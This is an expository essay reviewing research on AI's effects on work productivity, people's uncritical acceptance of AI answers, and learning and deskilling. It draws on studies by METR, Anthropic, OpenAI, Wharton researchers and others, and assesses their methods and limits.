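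The pay had also fallen, from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Tasks had become harder to time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR says its figures are probably a lower bound on the gain and only very weak evidence of its size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a March 2026 reanalysis, starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and reaches about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure.

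The refusals are also evidence, because people who turn down paid work to avoid working without a tool must value it. But the developers in the first trial believed their tools were helping when the tools were slowing them down.

In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to spend an hour building a data dashboard that would have taken a week by hand, but she would never have spent a week on it.

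METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed on two or more questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could examine published work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Even so, METR considers the survey's averages plausible.

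The 19% slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, and quoting it as a fact about current tools is a misuse. Experienced developers probably save time with the agents of late 2026, but no trial has established how much. The finding that people can misjudge their own speed by about 40 percentage points depends less on the model, because it concerns the users. Better tools also make the trials harder to run, since fewer people are willing to work without the tools.

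### Which tasks and users gain

Some trials have found clear gains, including several earlier ones on programming that Becker and colleagues summarise. Peng and colleagues found a speed-up of 56% when developers built a simple web server with AI, and Paradis and colleagues found one of 21% on another coding task. In a study by Weber and colleagues, AI increased the rate at which people met a task's requirements by 65%. These tasks were small and self-contained, and in the web server trial the developers could see the tests that their code had to pass. The models' training data also includes a great many simple web servers.

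Field studies of programming found increases in output of 14% to 51%, measured in lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (sets of changes submitted for others to review). A developer can produce more of any of these without doing more useful work, so the increases are weaker evidence of a benefit than they look.

Becker and colleagues also report that less experienced workers generally gained more. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) mentions the same pattern and cites four studies, including Noy and Zhang (2023) and Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025). This is probably because a model gives less experienced workers much of the knowledge that experts already have. Experts have less to learn from it and still have to explain the job and check the result. This may also explain the slowdown among METR's developers, who knew their projects better than the models did.

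Inexperienced people don't always do better with AI, however. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half of them could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other half had only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

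Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without, so this trial can't rule out a sizeable effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's completion rate to more than two and a half times that rate. In four of the five individual tasks, the completion rate was higher with AI, though not significantly. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their scores on biology benchmarks, which would have led most people to expect a larger difference. The result applies to novices using models from mid-2025, and doesn't show how much difference current models would make or whether trained scientists would benefit.

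The medical participants and the laboratory novices had little experience, like the workers who gain most in other trials, but the model could do less of their work for them. A model can finish, or nearly finish, a junior employee's email or a short program. It can't examine a patient or handle laboratory equipment, so its knowledge helps only if the person supplies the right facts and carries out the advice correctly. The sales manager from earlier sections is closer to the junior employee, because she produces a document. She is also like METR's developers, because she knows her customers better than the model does.

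Experience with AI may help too. PPC Land reports that, in Anthropic's March 2026 index, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded in more of their conversations than newer users, even after Anthropic controlled for task type, model and country. But people who get poor results are more likely to stop using a product, so some of the difference may come from who stayed, and comparing old and new users can't separate that from learning.

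In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), people in the highest-paid and lowest-paid occupations reported the largest productivity gains. They most often attributed these gains to doing new tasks. The older trials could hardly have detected such gains, because they gave everyone the same task and timed it. The gains on short, self-contained tasks should be at least as large with the models of late 2026, which often finish such tasks unaided. Less experienced workers may not continue to gain the most, because once a model does the whole task, the worker mainly judges the result, and experts are usually better at that.

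### How the labs estimate time saved

The labs' own figures are larger than most figures from trials. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* reported that Claude reduced the time people needed for a task by about 80%. For each of 100,000 conversations, Anthropic had Claude estimate how long a professional would have needed without AI and how long the user took with it. For developing a school curriculum, the estimates were 4.5 hours without AI and 11 minutes with it, a saving of 96%.

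Nobody timed a person doing these tasks without AI, so the figure depends on how accurately Claude estimates those times. Anthropic tested this on 1,000 software tasks whose actual times it knew. Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, though the developers knew far more about the projects. This is good evidence that Claude can distinguish long tasks from short ones, at least in software. But a correlation doesn't show that the estimates are right on average, and Anthropic found that they tended to be too high. If Claude's estimates for the tasks in its conversations are also too high, the 80% figure is too high as well.

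The estimate also leaves out the time people spend checking or refining the output outside the chat, which Anthropic says it can't count. That time makes a large difference for the sales manager, with her four-hour report, one-hour check and one faulty draft in ten.

| What the estimate counts | Average time with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 48 minutes | 80% |
| The conversation and the check | 108 minutes | 55% |
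| The conversation, the check and rewriting one report in ten | 132 minutes | 45% |

The numbers in the example are invented, but they show that an 80% saving in the chat window is compatible with the smaller savings in trials. Anthropic also compares the two, listing savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14% from randomized trials, and one negative result. It suggests that the difference may come from work outside the chat or from the older models used in the trials.

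Anthropic used the 80% figure to project that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. In January 2026, it lowered this projection to account for tasks that Claude fails to complete. The new projection was 1.2 points based on chat conversations, and 1.0 based on the more difficult work that customers send through Anthropic's programming interface. According to The Decoder, Claude succeeded in about 60% of the programming interface tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours.

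Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, which made its own product look less valuable, but the correction may still be too small. Multiplying the saving by the chance of success counts a failed attempt as zero time saved, when in fact the user has lost time on it and still has to do the job. Anthropic also notes that people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to manage, so the success rate would probably be lower across all of their work. On the other hand, the data came mainly from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models fail less often. By June 2026, Anthropic had begun surveying its users because it could not see Claude's effects outside their sessions (Anthropic, 2026).

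In an OpenAI survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, all of them OpenAI customers, respondents said they saved an average of 40 to 60 minutes on days when they used ChatGPT. Three quarters said that AI had improved the speed or quality of their output. METR's developers misjudged their own savings, but OpenAI's figure isn't necessarily wrong by the same amount. It is a modest claim, equal to 8% to 13% of an eight-hour day, and is well within the range of the trials' results.

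OpenAI also reports that workers who say they save more than ten hours a week use eight times as much computing credit as those who say they save nothing. It presents this as productivity rising with use. It could equally be that some jobs suit AI better, so people in those jobs both use it more and save more time.

Some of OpenAI's newer figures measure use instead of benefit. In its August 2026 studies of business customers, OpenAI treats the amount of text models produce per user as an indicator of how deeply a company uses AI. OpenAI also estimated that by May 2026, 70% of a sample of individual users had given Codex, its coding agent, at least one job that would take a person more than an hour. This is evidence that people delegate larger jobs than they used to, but it doesn't show whether they could use the results or how long they spent checking whether they could.

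One of the August studies, OpenAI's report on companies' use of ChatGPT, found no meaningful association between revenue per employee and how much employees used ChatGPT. Forlini (2026) points to this result in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*. The revenue figures date from before the companies adopted ChatGPT, so the result can't show whether AI raised revenue. It shows only that companies with higher revenue per employee did not go on to use ChatGPT more intensively. Forlini's main complaint is that OpenAI left the question of financial return unanswered. She also notes that the two academics among the five authors worked on the study as paid contractors for OpenAI.

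### Time that other people spend

Even a perfect measure of the sales manager's own time would leave out the time of the people who read her reports. In software, companies can track some of this automatically, because their systems record how long colleagues take to review a change and how many faults appear later. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes such records for 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, collected by the analytics company Faros AI. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI than before, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

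These data are the most recent and come from ordinary work, so they apply to late 2026 better than the trials do. However, the teams weren't randomly assigned, and the growth rates don't show which effect is larger in hours. If reviewing a change used to take 10 minutes and now takes 30, review time has risen by 200% but only 20 minutes, while the developer who wrote the change may have saved a whole morning.

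For office documents, the best-known evidence is a September 2025 survey about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40% of 1,150 full-time US desk workers had received some in the previous month. Recipients spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each case, according to eWeek's *AI Tools Flood Workplaces With ‘Workslop’*. BetterUp carried out the survey with Stanford's Social Media Lab. The company sells coaching to businesses, and the web page that presents the results also promotes its coaching platform as a way to turn AI spending into better performance.

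Alex Liebscher, a researcher at BetterUp, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that the two hours were about 20 minutes more than people would have needed if the sender hadn't used AI. Colleagues already had to fix each other's poor work before AI.

BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. Those two numbers agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who receive workslop, since $186 × 12 × 4,000 is $8.9 million. If the $186 covers the full two hours, counting only the extra 20 minutes would reduce it to about $32, and the company's annual cost to about $1.5 million.

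Like OpenAI's survey, this one relies on people's own estimates of time. Recipients also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and some may have blamed AI for ordinary bad writing. The survey asked only about bad AI work, so it can't show whether the time lost to such work exceeds the time recipients save when a colleague uses AI well. The 40% figure reflects the models of 2025 and how people used them then. Newer models write better reports, which should reduce the problem, but people also send more of what the models write.

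BetterUp is nevertheless right that a sender can save time by making more work for someone else. If the sales manager hands in her draft without reading it, she saves almost four hours. If each reader then needs an extra 20 minutes, the firm as a whole loses time once a dozen people have read it.

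## When users accept an answer without checking it

Handing in an unread AI draft can be careless or sensible, and researchers have several overlapping terms for it. Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to a tool, such as a written list or a calculator. Overreliance means accepting a system's wrong output when the person could have found the error. Cognitive surrender, a term from two researchers at the Wharton School, means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny.

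### A calculator, a doctor and an unread report

Hardly anyone repeats a calculator's long division by hand, but accepting the answer unchecked isn't enough to count as surrender. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' mathematics, explains that people who use a calculator hand over a narrow, well-defined step and keep control of how they solve the problem. When the sales manager divides this quarter's sales by last quarter's, she has already decided that growth is what matters, and she would notice an answer of 4,000%. If she pastes both tables into a chatbot and asks how the firm did, she also hands over the decisions about what to compare and what counts as good. She could use the same chatbot just for the division, so whether she is surrendering depends on what she hands over more than on the tool.

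A patient who takes the antibiotic her doctor prescribes without looking into it comes close to the definition of cognitive surrender, but few people would call her foolish. Even if the prescription is wrong, she has not over-relied on the doctor, because she could not have found the error. She trusts the doctor because of the doctor's training, a licence the doctor could lose, and perhaps years of good advice. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which introduced the term, similarly calls surrender to AI "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice. Whether surrender is a mistake therefore depends on how reliable the source is, and people often know less about an AI model's reliability than about a doctor's.

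Suppose the manager signs a report that a model wrote, without reading it. She has over-relied on the model if a figure is wrong and she would have spotted it, but not if every figure is right, because then there was no error to accept. It is harder to decide whether she has surrendered. Osmani (2026), in *Cognitive Surrender*, writes that in surrender "there is nothing you feel is left to check", but the manager may know that she ought to read the report and take the risk because it is late on a Friday. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), a paper about software teams, says that surrender can be intentional, and warns that the loss of understanding still builds up unnoticed.

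When an employee signs a report, head office will assume she has read it, whether or not she has. *Your Coworkers Are Becoming "Meat Proxies" for AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the software developer Niklas Gruhn uses the term "meat proxies" for people who forward a chatbot's output unread. Gruhn admits he has done it himself. He objects that the recipient could have asked the chatbot directly, and that the sender adds value only by understanding and checking the answer.

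### The Wharton experiments

Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people think it costs 10.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short, confident explanation. Participants didn't have to open the chat or follow its advice. They opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles.

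When participants opened the chat, they adopted 92.7% of the chatbot's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. News reports often give the second figure without that condition. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, writes that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the figure applies only to people who had opened the chat. Participants adopted the wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles for which the chatbot had one ready, whether or not they had opened the chat.

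The planted answers changed how many puzzles people solved. In a third experiment, with 450 people online, Shaw and Nave also tested whether money and feedback would make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

| Share of puzzles solved | Without AI | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
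| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people adopted a wrong answer from the chatbot on 42% of the puzzles, but wrong advice lowered the share they solved by only about 14 percentage points. The planted errors were ones people tend to make anyway, so many who agreed with the chatbot would have been wrong without it. Right and wrong advice were about equally common, and people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for people without it.

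The chatbot had a much larger effect on confidence, which participants rated at 77% with it and 65% without it. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who received more wrong answers. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

Monetary rewards and feedback raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%. Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduces surrender without eliminating it. But it helped people working without AI even more, so the gap between people with no advice and people given wrong advice widened from about 12 points to 19. That widening is uncertain because the no-AI figures come from a single puzzle per person. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the effect came from money and how much from feedback. Its feedback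 came within seconds, while people at work seldom learn so quickly that a figure was wrong. In another experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut the share solved without AI from 47% to 33%. Under that limit, people who used the chatbot repeatedly still solved 71% when it was right but only 12% when it was wrong.

Shaw and Nave count it as surrender when someone consults the chatbot and follows a wrong answer, and as offloading when someone rejects the wrong answer and solves the puzzle. In their experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, 73% of cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the remaining 7%, people rejected the advice but were still wrong. The measure records only what people did, so someone who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, got the wrong answer of 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as surrendering. By contrast,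 the multiple-choice survey questions in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, didn't detect surrender at all. The researchers found it only when students described their experience in their own words.

The data don't fully support the theory built on these experiments. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, and Shaw and Nave add AI as System 3. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they argue that AI now influences decisions as much as the other two. The experiments didn't compare the chatbot's advice with the same advice from a person or a printed answer sheet, so we can't tell from them whether people treat AI differently from other confident advice. Current models would also seldom get such puzzles wrong unless someone told them to, so the results are good evidence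 about what people do with a confident wrong answer, but not about how often they receive one.

### Knowing how well one has done

People could avoid much of this harm if they could tell when an answer was doubtful. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the model they used was almost always wrong.

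In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask for AI advice declined 3%. Another experiment also measured confidence and accuracy. Without AI, people answered 28% of the questions correctly and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. With AI, they answered 10% correctly and rated it at 76. People rarely declined even when the advice appeared on the screen unrequested. One experiment reminded people before each question that they would gain 10 cents for a right answer and lose 10 cents for a wrong one. With this money at stake, people with AI declined 8% of the questions and people without AI declined 41%. With no money at stake, people with AI declined 2%.

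Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has some reason to believe it about a uniform. The experiments don't show what people would do with a model that was usually right. Still, a confidence of 76 is hard to justify when people hadn't checked the answer and would otherwise have had to guess.

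AI can also raise people's scores while making them worse at judging how well they did. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people attempt 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with GPT-4o. Participants had to ask the model about each problem at least once. On average, they solved 13.0 problems but believed they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked without AI solved 9.5 on average.

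The participants also overestimated the model. They guessed that it would solve 17.7 of the problems alone, but it averaged 13.7. Much of their overconfidence may have come from overrating the tool. They also had little sense of which answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI judged their own scores slightly less accurately.

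About 59% of the participants described relying on the model heavily, often by copying in the question without assessing the reply. Fernandes and colleagues found that those who described using it more critically did not score significantly higher. The comparison with people who worked without AI relies on an earlier study, whose participants also overestimated their scores, though by less. A later summary, HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, describes two experiments with about 500 people, half of whom had no AI. The researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, but most AI users rarely asked more than one question per problem.

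### What office workers report

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. The respondents gave 936 examples of real tasks, which, unlike puzzles in an experiment, can have consequences for their jobs. They reported whether they had thought critically about each task and whether AI had changed the effort this took.

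Respondents said they had thought critically in about 59% of the examples. The odds of reporting critical thinking were roughly half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, and about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability. Respondents also said that AI reduced the effort of thinking in most examples, though less often for judging quality (55%) than for understanding and organising ideas (79%).

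The survey measured how much effort people said they made, so it can't show that they thought less or became worse at thinking. Lee and colleagues point out that people who reported less effort may have done as much critical thinking with AI's help, or may have confused ordinary effort with the effort of thinking critically. The link with confidence is also a correlation, and people may trust AI more on easy tasks, where it deserves more trust and there is less to think about.

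Fifty-five respondents said they didn't think critically about tasks they considered trivial, and 44 mentioned lack of time. A salesperson who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing his job said he had little time to think about the results. Another 58 said that it was hard to inspect the answers, in some cases because they didn't know the subject. One marketer left the checking to another part of the team, which is reasonable if those colleagues know about it and have the time. But a sales manager and her head office, for example, may each assume that the other is checking.

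### Whether better models make checking needless

Current models make far fewer mistakes than the ones in these experiments, which suggests that checking may become unnecessary. A simple formula helps to test the idea. Let *m* be the model's accuracy and *h* the person's own accuracy, and assume that the two are independent. Let *a* be the share of the model's right answers that the person accepts, and *r* the share of its wrong answers that the person rejects. After rejecting an answer, the person works out a new one. The accuracy of the final answers is then:

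accuracy = *m*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*] + (1 − *m*)*rh*

A person can end up with the right answer by accepting the model's answer when it is right, or by rejecting the model's answer and then working out the right one alone. When the model is wrong, only the second way is possible.

Suppose the sales manager is right 85% of the time on her own, accepts 95% of the model's right answers and rejects 20% of its wrong ones. The last two figures are close to those in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. If the model is right 90% of the time, her final accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9925 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 91%. If the model is right only half the time, her accuracy falls to about 58%, much worse than working alone. At these rates of accepting and rejecting answers, the model has to be right more than about 83% of the time to improve her accuracy.

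The formula also fits the experiment reasonably well. It predicts that people solve 73% of the puzzles when the chatbot is right and 27% when it is wrong, using Shaw and Nave's figures and counting the puzzles on which people never opened the chat. The actual figures were 71% and 31.5%. People did better than predicted with wrong advice partly because those who rejected it tended to be better than average at the puzzles, and the formula doesn't include differences in skill.

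The next table compares accepting every answer, checking lightly, and checking carefully. The light check catches 20% of the wrong answers, and the careful check catches 80%. With either check, the manager still accepts 95% of the right answers.

| Model's accuracy | Accept everything | Light check | Careful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 58% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 83% | 93% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
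| 99% | 99.0% | 98.4% | 98.9% |

The bottom row supports a stronger argument for accepting answers unchecked than saving time. When the model is right 99% of the time, both kinds of check make the results slightly worse, because the manager sees 99 right answers for every wrong one and may replace a right answer she rejects with a mistake of her own. Fernandes and colleagues' participants also scored slightly lower with the model than it scored alone, as did the doctors in some of the medical studies described earlier. Someone less accurate than the model can do better by leaving its answers alone, and this will apply to more people and more tasks as models improve.

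This argument depends on the kind of check. A manager who compares each figure with the ledger will hardly ever reject a correct one, so *a* is close to 1 and checking can only improve the results. Checking does harm when she replaces the model's judgement with her own, weaker one. Even if a company is right that people shouldn't second-guess its model's reasoning, it could still be wrong to suggest, as some advertisements do, that nobody needs to look at the output.

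People probably check less carefully when errors become rare, but the table assumes they don't. A manager who finds a mistake in every fifth draft will read the next one closely, but after fifty good drafts she is likely to skim. If the model's accuracy improves from 80% to 90% and she switches from a careful check to a light one, the accuracy of her final reports falls from 93% to 91%. A large enough improvement outweighs this effect, since even a light check gives 98.4% when the model is right 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues cite an older warning by the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that automating routine cases leaves people with only the exceptions, which they have had little practice handling. Whether AI users lose skill in this way is a separate question.

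Rare errors are hard to notice, which is a problem both for people who recommend checking and for those who think it unnecessary. Telling the manager to pay attention will do little if nobody can stay alert through fifty faultless reports. Checks that don't depend on alertness make more sense, such as a spreadsheet formula that compares the report's totals with the ledger. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, some students had the AI work in small steps that they could test, and edited its plan before it wrote any code. These habits apply a person's judgement where it has the most effect, and take less time than reading everything at the end.

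The formula also counts every error equally, although a misspelt name matters less than a wrong figure in a loan application. By the earlier calculation, if one draft in a hundred is faulty, leaving drafts unread is worthwhile only if an error does less harm than losing 104 hours of the manager's time. At one in a thousand, the threshold rises to about 1,000 hours. Most internal reports would then go unchecked, but an error in a statement to the bank could easily do more harm than that. A firm that uses the time it saves to send out ten times as many documents may also make as many errors as before.

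People also check because they have to answer for the result. One pharmacist in Lee and colleagues' survey double-checked a professional document because a mistake could have got her suspended. Nobody can suspend a model, although its maker might be liable in some cases. But people can sometimes be responsible for work without reading all of it. A factory director answers for products she has never seen, because she knows how the factory tests them and can stop the line. The sales manager could take responsibility for unread reports if she knew how often they were wrong and what happened when they were. She would still need to know what was in the report to explain to her director why sales in the north had fallen.

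The manager can only find out how often her drafts are wrong by checking some of them. The formula takes the model's accuracy as given, but nobody has measured it on her reports, and benchmark scores come from other tasks. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three newer models, which were often right about most of the films but all failed on the hardest question. A user could not have known from the models' average accuracy which answer to doubt. If the manager carefully checks a random tenth of her drafts, she will learn roughly how often the model makes mistakes in her work, and can then decide whether to read the rest. She would have to keep checking, because the model and the reports will both change.

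## What AI use does to learning and skill

A manager can check a sales report drafted by a model only if she knows what a good one looks like, and she probably learned that by writing reports. Staff who let a model write their reports may never learn this, and she may forget it if she stops writing her own. But her staff could also learn faster from a model than from her, because it can explain things at any hour and as often as they need.

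### Three outcomes and how to test them

Using AI can affect how well people perform with it, how much they learn from working with it, and whether they keep abilities they already have. Researchers call the loss of an ability through lack of practice "deskilling". People often conflate these outcomes in public debate, although each needs its own kind of study.

| Outcome | In the sales office | Design that can show it |
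|---|---|---|
| Performance with AI | A trainee writes better reports with the model | Randomized trial that scores work done with AI |
| Learning | After a month with the model, she writes better or worse reports without it than a trainee who practised alone | Randomized trial that ends with a test without AI, ideally some weeks later |
| Deskilling | After two years of skimming drafts, the manager misses things she used to notice | Repeated tests of skilled people without AI, compared with similar people who never used it |

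A trainee who never learned to write reports has not been deskilled, because she never had the skill to lose. Her firm may still be just as badly off as if she had learned it and then lost it.

Good performance with AI is easy to mistake for learning. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking: What students gain from ChatGPT and critical-thinking training* (2026) describes a randomized trial at Bocconi University in which 1,053 first-year students received access to ChatGPT, training in causal reasoning, both or neither. ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of the students' work. OpenAI accurately describes this as better work, but someone who reads only the title might think the students had learned more.

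### Practice with a chatbot that gives the answers

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested learning directly in a trial at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute mathematics sessions covering about 15% of the curriculum. Some practised with a GPT-4 chatbot that worked like ChatGPT, some with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints written by teachers, and some without AI.

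The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that students did 48% better on practice problems with a plain chatbot and 127% better with an AI tutor that gave hints. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The tutor's hints reduced this harm, but students who had used the tutor still did no better than those who had practiced without AI.

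In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in adults who solved fraction problems online. In their second experiment, 585 people first did three easy problems alone, then 11 more with or without GPT-5, and finally three without AI. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. On the last three problems, people who had used AI solved 71% and the control group solved 77%.

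Researchers often express such gaps in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD moves a student from the middle of the class to the 58th percentile, and a gain of 1 SD to the 84th. The gap in the second experiment was 0.20 SD. The first experiment found a gap of 0.45 SD, but it removed weak participants more effectively from the control group than from the AI group, which may have inflated the result. The paper's evidence about persistence is also weaker than its title suggests. In the first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the control group. In the second, they skipped 10%, compared with 7%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

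People who mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Part of that gap may come from chance or from differences between the people, rather than from how they used the AI. The 37 people who said they had ignored the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither group used the AI, so that gap must come from chance or from differences between the people. Participants also weren't paid for right answers, so they had little reason to practise.

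Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied working adults learning something new. They did the research at Anthropic, which deserves credit for publishing a result unfavorable to products like its own. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

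The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The difference of 0.74 standard deviations would put the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the group without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster, though everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

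Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
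| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI, and the other 12 averaged 33%. The groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. But two of the best-scoring patterns involved AI-written code, so getting code from the assistant did not by itself prevent learning.

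The trial doesn't show that AI makes its users "slower and dumber", though people treated it as proof of this, as Goedecke complains in *How does AI impact skill formation?*. The AI users were, if anything, slightly faster. The quiz covered what participants had learned about one library in half an hour and didn't test whether they had lost any skill they had before.

### Trials in which students learned more

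In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor they built for a Harvard physics course with classroom teaching. According to the preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, 194 students in two groups each took two lessons, one with the tutor and one in class. The class was a demanding comparison because students worked on problems together with feedback from the teacher, which should teach more than a lecture. In a conference abstract, Miller and Kestin describe learning gains "approaching a standard deviation".

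The tutor was very different from the plain chatbot in Turkey. KQED reports that Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for class and told it to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer. He doesn't think the tutor should replace teachers. The trial is good evidence that a language model can teach well when an expert prepares it for a particular lesson. It doesn't show what students learn when they open ChatGPT at home, and because it covered only two lessons, it can't show how long the gains last.

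Ordinary ChatGPT can help too. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI, and about 70% of them did. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, the half with access averaged about 63.5% and the others 56.3%, a gain of 0.28 SD. Contractor and Reyes estimate that 17% to 22% of that gain came from students who broke the rules of the test.

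A week later, the students took another test, this time unannounced. Those who had been allowed AI were still ahead by 3.9 percentage points, or 0.21 SD, and nobody broke the rules this time. The evidence for a lasting gain is weaker, since a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if AI had no effect. The group that had used AI also wrote somewhat better new essays without it.

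Contractor and Reyes used the same model as Shen and Tamkin, yet one trial found a gain and the other a loss. Much of the difference probably comes from the participants' goals. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as they could. Contractor and Reyes told the students that their main task was to learn, and rewarded right answers with lottery tickets. The students also had a fixed block of time, so they gained little by rushing. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching.

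Homework may be closer to the programmers' situation, because a student who finishes early can stop. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI users lost exam marks mainly if they were among the fastest to finish their homework. Those who took as long as students without AI did just as well. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could solve, and later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. Such records can't rule out other changes in students over the same years, but they come from ordinary study rather than a laboratory experiment. Rismanchian, who studied data from the mathematics tutor ALEKS, makes a similar point to FutureEd: using AI as a tutor should increase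 the time students spend on a problem, but the data show the opposite.

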